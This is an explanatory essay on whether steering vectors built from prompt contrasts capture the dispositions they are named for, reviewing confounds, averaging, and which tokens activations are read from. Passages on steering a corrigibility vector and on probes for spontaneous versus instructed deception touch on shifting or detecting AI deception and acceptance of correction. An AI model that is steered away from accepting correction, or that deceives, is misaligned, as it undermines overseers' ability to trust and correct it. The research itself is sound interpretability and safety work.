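# Does a steering vector derived from a prompt capture the disposition the prompt evokes?

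## How a prompt is turned into a steering vector, and what the vector is taken to mean

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it generates text, to change its behaviour. Many steering vectors come from prompts. A researcher gives the model an instruction such as "be sycophantic" (flatter users and agree with whatever they believe), records the internal state, records it again without the instruction or under the opposite one, and subtracts the second recording from the first. Adding the difference to the model's state on a new question often makes the answer more sycophantic, even with no instruction in the prompt.

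The technique is appealing largely because it needs no training and lets users adjust the strength of a trait. The vectors also have uses beyond steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses them to audit the traits of open-weight models, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses them to shape the reward a model receives in training. All these uses assume that the vector for sycophancy, for example, represents sycophancy rather than something else that changed when the instruction was added to the prompt.

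### Activations, and why a concept might be a direction

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how a language model generates text. A tokenizer cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number, so "cat" might become 1777. The model looks up a vector for each number, then passes these vectors through a series of layers that modify them. Within a layer, an attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

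The vector at one token and one layer is an activation, written h. In GPT-2-XL, an early model that appears in much steering work, it has 1,600 entries. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the activation, so the activation is a running sum of all earlier components' outputs. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and the usual reference for it is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). This additive design makes steering possible, because a vector added at layer 13, for example, becomes part of the sum, reaches every later layer, and influences later tokens through attention.

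The belief that one vector could stand for one concept is older than today's models. In word embeddings, "king" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a fixed displacement in the space. The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as a sum with one vector per concept:

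h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If activations have this form, subtracting one activation from another that shares every concept except one leaves the vector of that concept. Braun adds a property that steering also needs, that the length of the vector along a direction encodes how strongly the concept is present. There is reason to expect such structure because networks consist largely of linear maps, which handle directions easily, and because the repeated rescaling of activations between layers favours information that survives a change of length.

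Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, on which they represent some features that way. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute, and evidence that one model represents one feature linearly is little evidence for other features or other models. Finding a linear representation can also depend heavily on picking the right concept. In one case from the survey, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers with one flat boundary, on the activations of a model that had learned the board game Othello. The probes told black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers used the labels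 "my stone" and "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stone was on each square rather than by its color. "Sycophancy" could similarly be the wrong description of what a model represents.

Lee and colleagues also point out that the main theoretical results cover only the last layer, just before the model produces its probabilities. Researchers mostly steer in the middle layers, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given trait has a direction there.

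### From one pair of prompts to many

Two lines of arithmetic cover most of the methods:

v = mean(h with the prompt) − mean(h without it, or under the opposite prompt)

h′ = h + a·v

Both means are taken over many inputs at the same layer, so v, the difference in means, has as many entries as h. The number a is the steering coefficient. Setting it to 0 has no effect, raising it amplifies the trait, and a negative value pushes the model away from the trait. Most work uses constant steering, which adds the same a·v at every token. The methods differ in which texts they contrast, at which tokens they record h, and where they add v back.

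Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and called the method Activation Addition. They pad the two prompts to equal length, run each through the model up to a chosen layer, and subtract one set of activations from the other, position by position. They then multiply the result by a coefficient (typically below 15) and add it to the activations of the user's prompt at a chosen position. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector built from the word "weddings" made GPT-2-XL bring up weddings in over 90% of its completions at the best layer, compared with about 2% without the vector.

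When v comes from a single pair of prompts, it contains every difference between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by using hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeats a multiple-choice question, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. They record the activation at the letter, average the differences over all pairs, and add the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. They argue that because the question is identical within a pair, subtraction cancels the confounding variables and isolates the behaviour. The contrast comes from the answer the researchers wrote in, not from an instruction to the model.

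The results were good but uneven. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the hallucination vector with a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer on test questions from 0.54 to 0.78. The sycophancy vector was meant to raise the sycophancy score but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

A literal "with the prompt minus without it" appears in Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*. One input asks for some facts about Lionel Messi; its partner makes the same request and adds that the output must be valid JSON, a data format. They record the activation at the last token of the input, subtract, average over many base requests and rescale the result to length one, which gives a direction u. Then they choose the coefficient afresh for each activation:

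a = z̄ − h·u

Here h·u measures the current activation's component along u, and z̄ is the average of that measure on inputs that contain the instruction. The addition therefore brings every activation's component along u to the level that the written instruction would typically produce. Across four small models, with no instruction in the text, this raised compliance with format instructions from around 10% to around 30%.

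### The persona-vector recipe

Format is easy to check, character less so. For traits such as sycophancy many researchers now follow a recipe that Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025 under the title *Persona Vectors*. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reuse it for ten personality traits, and their account together with those of other adopters gives these steps:

1. A strong language model receives the name and a short description of the trait. It writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), forty questions and a scoring guide. One prompt in each pair demands the trait and the other demands its opposite. Twenty questions serve for extraction and twenty stay in reserve for testing.
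2. The model under study answers the twenty extraction questions under each of the ten system prompts.
3. Another language model acts as judge and scores every answer from 0 (no trace of the trait) to 100. Answers to a positive prompt stay in the data if they score above 50, and answers to a negative prompt if they score below 50.
4. For each answer that remains, the researchers average the activations over the tokens of the answer, separately at every layer.
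5. They average again over all positive answers and over all negative ones, and subtract. This yields one vector per layer, from which they pick the layer that steers best.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, extract a steering vector for empathy from a small Llama model. Their positive prompt asks for deep understanding and compassion, and their negative prompt asks for detachment and a focus on facts. A typical question is how the model would support a close friend who has just lost a job. They paired each of ten prompts with all forty questions, which gave 400 answers for the extraction.

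Papers that use this method change some of its details. *Persona Matters* (2026), for example, also drops answers that the judge scores below 50 for coherence (being readable and making sense), and it takes the vector from a layer about halfway up the model.

The filter in step 3 improves on earlier methods. Models sometimes ignore or refuse a system prompt, and without a filter those answers would enter the average under the wrong label. Step 4 similarly ties the vector to text in which the model displays the trait, and leaves out the tokens of the instruction itself. But as the replication in *Anatomy of Post-Training* makes explicit, the system prompt still precedes the answer while the model processes it, so attention can carry information about the prompt into every answer token. The choice of tokens matters a good deal, as the section on readout will show.

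In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues applied the recipe to 240 traits, such as "acerbic" and "speculative", in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Four dimensions account for 70% of the variation among the 240 vectors in two of the models, and seven do in the third. The largest dimension runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive. Much of a vector labelled with a single trait may therefore reflect a few broad contrasts that it shares with dozens of others. Lu and colleagues doubt that a persona corresponds fully to one linear direction.

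### What the vector may contain, and three claims about it

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, topics, formats and wordings. A sycophantic model, for example, praises a weak poem and abandons a correct answer to a sum when the user objects, whether it is writing in bullet points or prose. An incidental feature is any other difference between the contrasted prompts, such as their wording, length, format or topic, or whether they contain an instruction at all.

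A sample pair of prompts for "impolite" from Lu and colleagues shows how easily such features get in. One prompt tells the model to be harsh and not to soften its language. The other tells it to stay respectful "even when expressing your true opinion", so only the polite prompt mentions opinions. Using five pairs dilutes an accidental difference like this one, unless all five share it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that even when a concept has a direction, the direction researchers recover from a finite set of contrasts may include other factors that co-occur with the concept in the data.

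Stolfo and colleagues examined what their instruction vectors contain by computing which vocabulary tokens each vector makes more likely. For the JSON vector, these include "JSON" and an opening brace. For the vector for answering in Urdu, they include "Islam" and "Pakistan". Stolfo and colleagues count this as a sign of success because the words are related to the instruction. They are loosely related, but an answer in Urdu can be about any topic, so a vector that makes "Pakistan" more likely contains a topic as well as a language.

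The evidence is more direct for Contrastive Activation Addition. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested it on 40 datasets and two models. They randomised whether A or B marked the answer that shows the behaviour, so that neither letter could dominate the vector. Steering still worked better for one letter than for the other, and the favoured letter varied by dataset. They conclude that in many cases the vector may not correspond to the intended concept.

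A prompt can also evoke more than it names. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented character who loves both owls and acacia trees. When a system prompt told such a model to prefer owls, it also said it preferred acacias in 56% of its answers to questions about trees. A model without that training never did. If a vector derived from the owl prompt also produced the preference for acacias, it would suit a researcher who wants to capture what the prompt does to this model, but not one who wants to isolate a liking for owls.

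It also depends on how much the researcher claims. Papers on steering often slide between three statements:

- Adding the vector changes the behaviour.
- Adding the vector changes the behaviour in the way the prompt does.
- The vector is the variable through which the prompt works.

A steering experiment can by itself show that behaviour changed. Feng and colleagues, for example, scored answers for how outgoing they were, and the score rose from 45 without steering to 85 at a coefficient of 1 and 98 at 2. Their vector for self-interest had a smaller effect, with scores of 8, 13 and 21. Averages like these can hide differences between inputs. In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the individual inputs in the opposite direction. Even a large, uniform effect doesn't show where the vector came from, because a vector with no connection to any prompt could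 produce it.

To show that the vector acts as the prompt does, researchers must compare a steered model with a prompted one on the same questions. The two should match in their exceptions and side effects as well as in their average score. Suppose a sycophancy prompt makes a model flatter people's poems but leaves its arithmetic alone, while the vector makes it flatter the poems and also get the arithmetic wrong. The vector then changes sycophancy, but not in the same way as the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues' results already suggest a gap, since models followed format instructions 60 to 90% of the time when the instructions were written out and about 30% of the time with the vector alone.

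The claim about the variable concerns what happens inside the model when the prompt is present and no vector is added. If it is true, removing the activation's component along v while keeping the prompt should eliminate the sycophancy. Copying that component from a run with the prompt into a run without it should produce the sycophancy, and copying the rest of the activation should make no difference. Adding v to an unprompted model tests none of these predictions, because v and the prompt could produce sycophancy in different ways.

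Even if this last claim is true, constant steering may not imitate the prompt. The prompt could work entirely through the direction v but move the activation by a large amount at one token and hardly at all at the next, and no single coefficient can reproduce that pattern.

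## What subtraction and averaging remove, and what they leave in

To a first approximation, the difference between a model's activations with and without "be sycophantic" in the prompt is a sum:

dᵢ = disposition + instruction + wording + format + topicᵢ + noiseᵢ

The index i identifies the pair. "Disposition" is the shift toward flattery, and "instruction" is whatever changes when a prompt contains a command of any kind. "Wording" covers the command's words and length, "format" covers the layout of the prompt and the answer, and "topic" covers any difference in subject matter between the two texts. "Noise" is everything else specific to one pair. The sum assumes that the terms add without interacting, which is only roughly true.

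Subtraction removes what the two texts share. This includes the contribution of the question, which appears in both texts, and any component that the model adds to every activation regardless of the text. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi found such a component in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model (*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, 2024). Activations on random text have a large negative value along one direction, but the steering vectors they built by subtraction do not.

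Averaging over n pairs then shrinks whatever varies at random around zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but leaves unchanged any term that is the same in every pair. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing the layer to steer, writes each difference as the mean plus a residual, and the residuals sum to zero by definition. The mean therefore contains everything that differs consistently between the two sides, and neither subtraction nor averaging separates the disposition from the other consistent differences.

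Braun points out that the vector does not depend on how positive and negative activations are paired, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. Pairing helps only because it gives both sides the same mix of questions. The filter in the persona-vector recipe can unbalance that mix because it drops answers individually. For example, if a model refuses to flatter users about their health, the filter removes the health questions from the sycophantic side but leaves them on the other. The vector then has a component that points away from health topics.

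*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which researchers sort examples by whether the model succeeded or failed at a two-way classification. If most failures are on examples with one label, the difference in means between the two groups mostly captures a preference for the other label.

### Why more pairs do not help

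A toy example with three dimensions shows the limit of averaging. In every pair, the disposition contributes 2 to the first dimension and "I have been instructed" contributes 1.5 to the second. The topic contributes +3 or −3 to the third, at random. The table compares typical vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

| Pairs | Typical vector | Cosine with the pure disposition | Cosine with the vector from unlimited pairs |
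|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1.5, 3) | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 100 | (2, 1.5, 0.3) | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | (2, 1.5, 0.03) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | (2, 1.5, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The vector (2, 1.5, 0) has length 2.5, so its cosine with the disposition (2, 0, 0) is 2/2.5, or 0.8. Adding more pairs doesn't raise the cosine, and neither does multiplying the vector by a larger coefficient, because that scales both components equally.

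Researchers can estimate only the last column, because nobody has the pure disposition to compare with. Braun estimated it for 36 datasets by comparing vectors from random subsets with a vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. A result like this shows that the average has converged, but not that it has converged on the right direction.

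*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens in practice. Repeated draws of 200 to 500 samples from one type of prompt gave nearly identical vectors, with cosines above 0.99. Vectors for the same behaviour from different types of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so these stable directions can't all represent the disposition alone.

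Braun and colleagues also measured how closely the individual differences in a dataset align with their mean. Closer alignment predicted more effective steering, so it is useful to check before deploying a vector. But a constant confound also increases alignment, so high alignment is poor evidence that the data are uncontaminated. In the toy example, a single pair has a cosine of 0.64 with the mean. Without the instruction component, the pairs would be (2, 0, 3) and (2, 0, −3), and the cosine would drop to 0.55.

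Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, added a constant confound to real data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions in its examples into five topic groups. They made two versions of the data, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single group. From each version, they computed a vector for a concept by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for that concept.

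With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up about 72% of its squared length. Its steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and attention to the user's request, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the researchers deleted the topic component, the score rose to 0.583, so the vector had still contained the concept.

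They could delete the topic because they had planted it and knew its direction. Their own method works without topic labels. It keeps the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do, and it reached 0.543 on the skewed data. But a confound that occurs only with the target concept would pass this filter, and the wording of a sycophancy prompt is such a confound.

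### Forty datasets and a bias that survived balancing

Tan and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence that steering vectors contain incidental features. They drew mainly on the Model-Written Evaluations, for which a language model wrote 1,000 questions on each of more than 100 behaviours. They picked three datasets at random from each category of persona, then added the sycophancy, truthfulness and AI-risk datasets that earlier work on Contrastive Activation Addition had used. The 40 datasets range from an interest in music to a willingness to use physical force for benevolent ends. They used 40% of each dataset's questions to extract the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing.

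Tan and colleagues mainly tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, steered at layer 13, and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, steered at layer 21. For each test question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They did this at each of seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it should promote. They call questions with a negative slope anti-steerable.

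In a dataset about accepting neutral changes to the model's goals, most slopes clustered around a single positive value. Datasets with weaker steering often had two clusters, and where one cluster was negative, up to almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

Tan and colleagues suspected that the answer format was affecting how well steering worked. They had randomised which letter marked each answer, and Yes and No where relevant, so the format term should average to zero. Yet steering toward accepting goal changes worked better when B marked that answer, while steering on a self-awareness dataset worked better when A marked the target answer. Across datasets, steering generally worked better toward Yes than toward No. This differs from the familiar tendency of models to favour one letter whatever the question, because a fixed preference would shift the line relating answer preference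 to steering strength up or down without changing its slope.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the pattern. Suppose that adding the vector increases the model's preference for the behaviour by b and for the letter A by c. The slope is then b + c when A marks the behaviour and b − c when B does. If b is 0.5 and c is 1, the slopes are 1.5 and −0.5. If A marks the behaviour in half the inputs, the other half move the wrong way, even though the average slope of 0.5 suggests that the vector works modestly well. In some datasets, the answer's letter and whether it was Yes or No explained a large part of the variation in slopes, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

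One possible reason c survives the balancing is that the letter terms aren't mirror images. If the letter contributes 1.5 toward A in half the pairs and only 0.5 toward B in the other half, the average is still 0.5 toward A. Another is that the vector contains no letter component, and later layers respond more strongly to the same addition in one arrangement than in the other. Tan and colleagues lean toward the first explanation, a contaminated vector, but we can't tell from slopes alone which is right. Nguyen and colleagues, working with newer Llama and Qwen models, found that the differences between paired activations split into two groups along an answer-polarity axis. They attribute the axis to the multiple-choice format and found that it didn't separate positive from negative examples. That suggests balancing can cancel the letter in the mean, and it makes the second explanation more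 plausible than it was in 2024.

Tan and colleagues found that datasets that steered well in Llama also tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlations remained high when they added Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b, and they conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. We would expect this pattern if the contrast set determines what the vector contains, but also if different models represent the same behaviours in similar ways.

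They also extracted vectors under a neutral system prompt and applied them after adding text such as "You are a sycophant" or its denial. Steerability with the added text correlated with steerability without it (0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen) but was lower on average. The more the added text changed the model's unsteered behaviour, the less well the vectors transferred. A vector for a disposition should still work when the system prompt changes, and these vectors did so only in part.

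All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, a limitation that Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Braun and colleagues kept the format and one of the models but varied how they built the contrast for extraction, adding explicit instructions to show the behaviour, worked examples or both. Every version steered in the intended direction on average but moved the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of test questions.

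Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, studied free-form answers using the persona-vector recipe. They attribute much of the unevenness in steering to a poor choice of layer and coefficient. This is a more hopeful diagnosis than Tan and colleagues' because a better search can fix the problem. But they also found traits for which the prompt pairs give similar directions within each question and different directions across questions. Traits whose direction varied more across questions tended to have a worse best steering result (a correlation of −0.46). For such a trait, the terms in the sum interact, and the average direction fits no single question well.

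Their data also show why a large number of pairs can be misleading. Five prompt pairs and 100 questions yield 500 differences, but only five wordings of the contrast. The effect of the wording is therefore averaged over only five examples, and doubling the number of questions would not reduce it.

### When every example has the same topic

Tan and colleagues' dataset on accepting neutral goal changes was among the most steerable of the 40, and many later papers use it as a standard example. It's meant to capture corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. In one question, the model is told that it will now be less helpful to users who don't pay and is asked whether it consents. Mayne and colleagues built a vector from 290 such pairs and noted that every question concerns changing how a language model behaves. They warn that the vector may include features related to computer science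 and language modelling, but they did not test this.

The question is the same within each pair, so subtraction removes any component that represents only the topic of computing. It does not remove interactions between the topic and the disposition. What the model computes when it consents to a change in its own programming may differ from what it computes when it accepts a correction to a recipe or an essay. If every pair concerns programming, the part specific to programming is present in every difference, and averaging keeps it along with the general part. The data would look the same whether the vector represented "accept correction" or "agree to be reprogrammed".

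A test would need questions in which someone corrects the model about something other than changes to AI systems, because more questions about those changes would not help. If a vector derived from questions on other topics pointed in a different direction, or if the original vector had no effect on the model's answers to them, the narrower reading would be right.

### Building cleaner contrasts

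The obvious remedy is to make the two sides differ as little as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this with pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", using 100 subjects per concept supplied by a language model. The two sentences differ only in the last word, so their length, syntax and topic match. They still differ in both the emotion and the word for it, and no text pair of this kind can separate the two. The paper also uses pairs of images that show the same scene with only the emotion changed, and these contain no emotion word.

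In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) observe that the usual contrast sets differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing, and they treat constructing the contrast as the central problem. Their method, based on the word game Hangman, uses pairs of prompts that each ask the model to guess a word from a list of clues. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", the prompt for "bank" lists money, finance, teller and account, and the prompt for "treasury" lists money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues hold the subject area constant, and the remaining clues point to one word or the other. This is harder to do for a disposition, which doesn't fit as easily into one word.

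GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. Four filters then cut them to about 130:

1. A fixed set of rules drops a pair if a clue gives the answer away, is too generic (such as "thing"), or if the two lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checks the pair again for leaks, balance and whether the shared clues really fit both words.
3. A linear classifier tries to tell the two sides apart from the activations of the model under study. Pairs go if it does little better than chance.
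4. The last filter merges lists that are nearly the same.

The first two filters remove incidental differences, and the fourth prevents duplicates from inflating the sample. The third confirms only that the model's activations differ between the two lists, so an incidental difference would be enough to pass it.

Wang and colleagues use another method for a difference they can't match. A vector from "treasury" to "bank" removes "treasury" as well as adding "bank", so they built vectors to "bank" from five different words and averaged them. Because the starting word varied, averaging could reduce its effect. That effect was large, since the cosines between such vectors were only about 0.3 to 0.4. Across 15 target words, the combined vectors scored an average of 1.46 out of 2 on sentences that called for the target, compared with 1.28 for the single vectors.

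The same construction was also tested on behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. For honesty, one set of clue lists evokes the word "honest" and the other evokes "sycophantic", "hedge" or "sidestep". The table compares the results with those from Contrastive Activation Addition. Scores run from 0 to 2, and a high score is bad in the columns where the behaviour is inappropriate.

| | Refusal, harmful requests | Refusal, harmless requests | Disagreement, misguided claims | Disagreement, reasonable opinions |
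|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Clue lists (Wang and colleagues) | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

Compared with the other method's vectors, the vectors from clue lists changed behaviour more where a change was intended and about half as much elsewhere, as we would expect if they had fewer incidental components. But the comparison doesn't show that matching caused the difference, because the two methods also differ in the task they give the model and in how many contrasts they average. Wang and colleagues call the behavioural results preliminary.

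The cleaner contrast comes from prompting the model only to think of a word. During extraction, the model is never told to be honest and never produces an honest answer. The resulting vector may be a better tool for making a model honest, but it reveals little about what the prompt "be honest" does inside the model.

### When the instruction is the contrast

A researcher who wants to know what a prompt does can't simply remove the instruction. If one side has an instruction and the other has none, that difference is in every pair, and matching can't remove it without removing the contrast.

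The persona-vector recipe improves on this by giving both sides an instruction. In the toy example, each side would then contribute 1.5 to the second dimension, and the two would cancel. But they cancel exactly only if both prompts are instructions to the same degree. Most assistants already try to be polite, so "be polite" requires little change, while "be rude" requires the model to depart from its training. If the rude prompt contributed 1.5 and the polite one 0.5, subtraction would leave a component of 1, which would represent something like "obey an unusual order" or "play a part". Subtracting the average over prompts for many different traits, as Xenos and colleagues do with concepts, would remove what all those instructions share, but not what is specific to an order to be rude.

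Some evidence suggests that such components do get into vectors. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports an attempt to build a vector that would make a model prioritize system instructions over the user's. In the cases examined, the vector made the model follow instructions more closely regardless of who gave them. This evidence is modest because the vector's effects somewhat resembled those of random vectors.

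*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that spontaneous and instructed deception have substantial components in common in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Linear classifiers trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, but classifiers trained on instructed deception did less well on spontaneous deception. This asymmetry would be expected if instructed deception consists of deception plus something else, because a classifier trained on it can rely on the extra part, which is missing when the model deceives without being told to.

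In steering, by contrast, directions from instructed deception transferred better than those from spontaneous deception. The paper suggests that a model represents deception more strongly when the prompt demands it. The labels also came from different sources. A judge decided which spontaneous answers were deceptive, while the instructed answers were labeled according to their prompts. Errors by the judge would add noise to the spontaneous direction. So a vector derived from instructions can steer better and still contain more than the disposition.

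In a contrast between instructions, being sycophantic and being told to be sycophantic always change together, so averaging cannot separate them. To separate them, researchers would need both sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, each with and without the instruction. Comparing sycophantic with non-sycophantic answers under the same prompt would cancel the instruction term and give (2, 0, 0) in the toy example.

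Some of the necessary answers already exist. Models sometimes flatter users without being prompted to, and the persona-vector filter discards answers in which the model ignored the prompt. The discarded answers would need careful handling, because a model that disobeys a sycophancy prompt may be refusing rather than answering frankly. The vector would then include refusal in place of the instruction.

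## Which tokens the activations are read from

A conversation that opens with "be sycophantic" also contains the user's question, a few template tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, and the answer. Each token has its own activation at every layer, so one prompt can yield many different vectors. The persona-vector recipe averages the activations over the answer's tokens. *SYNC* (2026) justifies this by arguing that a persona belongs to a response as a whole rather than to any single token. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) instead uses the last token of the prompt, because that activation reflects the model's state before it generates anything.

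Activations read before the answer letter can give a very different direction from those read after it. When Braun compared vectors from different types of prompt, every pair with a cosine similarity below 0.25 had one vector from each position.

### Before and after the behaviour

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, measured how much the choice of tokens matters for steering. They steered three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters toward four families of targets: mentioning an everyday thing such as cats or coffee (11 targets), adopting a persona or style such as being happy, flattering or full of emoji (7 targets), refusing every request, and giving readable but nonsensical answers.

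Each target had 16 source texts, in three forms. For the emoji target, the prompt-only text is a request for a calming evening habit, with an instruction to answer in an emoji-heavy style. The prompt-and-answer text adds a reply full of emoji, and the answer-only text is that reply alone. Activations were either taken from the last token of each text or averaged over all its tokens.

The later steps were the same for every source. They added the vector only while the model generated its answer, searched a fixed set of layers and coefficients, and kept the best result for each source. The test questions, such as "What supports creativity?", never mentioned the target. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable. The table gives success rates averaged over the four families and over four or five ways of turning activations into a vector, including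 the difference in means.

| Source text | Tokens read | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | All, averaged | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | All, averaged | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
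| Answer only | All, averaged | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The answer-only texts gave the weakest vectors, even though they are full of the target behaviour. When Ye and colleagues chose the layers and coefficient on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still scored 0.20 to 0.29 higher than the averaged answer in every model. The size of the gap depends on the judge. With a more lenient judge, Gemma-3-27B, the average scores were 0.84 for the last prompt token, 0.80 for the averaged prompt and answer, and 0.63 for the averaged answer alone.

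Ye and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of activation. Execution-boundary states occur just before a behaviour, as the model prepares to produce it, and post-realization traces occur after the behaviour has appeared in the text. A classifier might detect emoji equally well from both, but only the execution-boundary state is part of the process that produces the emoji. Adding a post-realization trace to another conversation might therefore have little effect.

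The cleanest comparison in the table is between the last token of the prompt and the last token of the prompt and answer, because both include the instruction and only the finished answer differs. Success falls from 0.476 to 0.248, as the explanation predicts. But if traces were always worse, success on Gemma should have fallen in all four categories. With the difference in means, it fell from 0.934 to 0.690 for personas and from 0.537 to 0.037 for refusal, but rose from 0.709 to 0.847 for everyday things and from 0.886 to 0.971 for nonsense.

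Ye and colleagues also wrote prompts that stop just before the behaviour. For the target "dog", one ends with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The best version put an instruction and three worked examples before this opening, and its success was 0.389 in Llama, 0.640 in Qwen and 0.625 in Gemma. With the examples alone, success dropped to between 0.160 and 0.281, even though the model was still about to write the target word. Ye and colleagues suggest that examples alone may not reliably prepare the model. Alternatively, the instruction itself may add something that helps with steering.

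A further experiment used 16 tasks with a single short answer, such as giving the opposite of "big". The task is finished once the model has written "small", so preparation and trace can't overlap. In all three models, vectors read before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that contained it. This supports the distinction between preparation and trace, but the text with the answer also lacked instructions and examples, and its vector was averaged over the whole text.

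### Tail subtraction

The last token before the behaviour also reflects things unrelated to the target, such as the final question and the opening words of the answer. Ye and colleagues remove these with a procedure they call tail subtraction:

1. Take a full prompt with the instruction, the worked examples, the final question and the opening of an answer.
2. Make a second prompt, the tail, from only the final question and the opening of the answer.
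3. Record the last token of each, and subtract: dᵢ = hᵢ(full) − hᵢ(tail).
4. Average the differences over all the prompts, or take the main direction along which they vary.

The two activations are often similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, so a large part of the full activation comes from the last few words. The next table shows how steering success changed when vectors were built by averaging.

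| | No subtraction | Minus neutral prompts | Minus the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

With the main direction of variation in place of the average, the gains over neutral prompts were smaller, between 0.09 and 0.12.

Ye and colleagues describe the resulting signal as cleaner. This is true for the question and the opening of the answer, which are identical in the two prompts and so cancel in every pair. The neutral prompts have different openings, which cancel only on average, and 16 prompts is a small sample.

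The neutral prompts also contain an instruction and examples, so subtracting them removes some of what the model computes in response to being instructed. Subtracting the tail leaves that component in full, because the tail contains no instruction or examples. Part of the gain in steering may come from this component. Tail subtraction produces a stronger vector, but it again confounds the disposition with the instruction to display it.

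### Why work on persona traits points the other way

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the persona-vector recipe, also studied how the source text affects steering. Ye and colleagues note that Chen's study, which used a small set of persona traits, reached a different conclusion from their own.

"Averaging over the answer" means different things in the two papers. The persona-vector recipe keeps the system prompt in context, whereas Ye and colleagues' answer-only texts have no prompt. Their closest match to the recipe is the average over both prompt and answer, which scored 0.426, compared with 0.198 for the answer-only texts, but that average also includes the prompt's own tokens.

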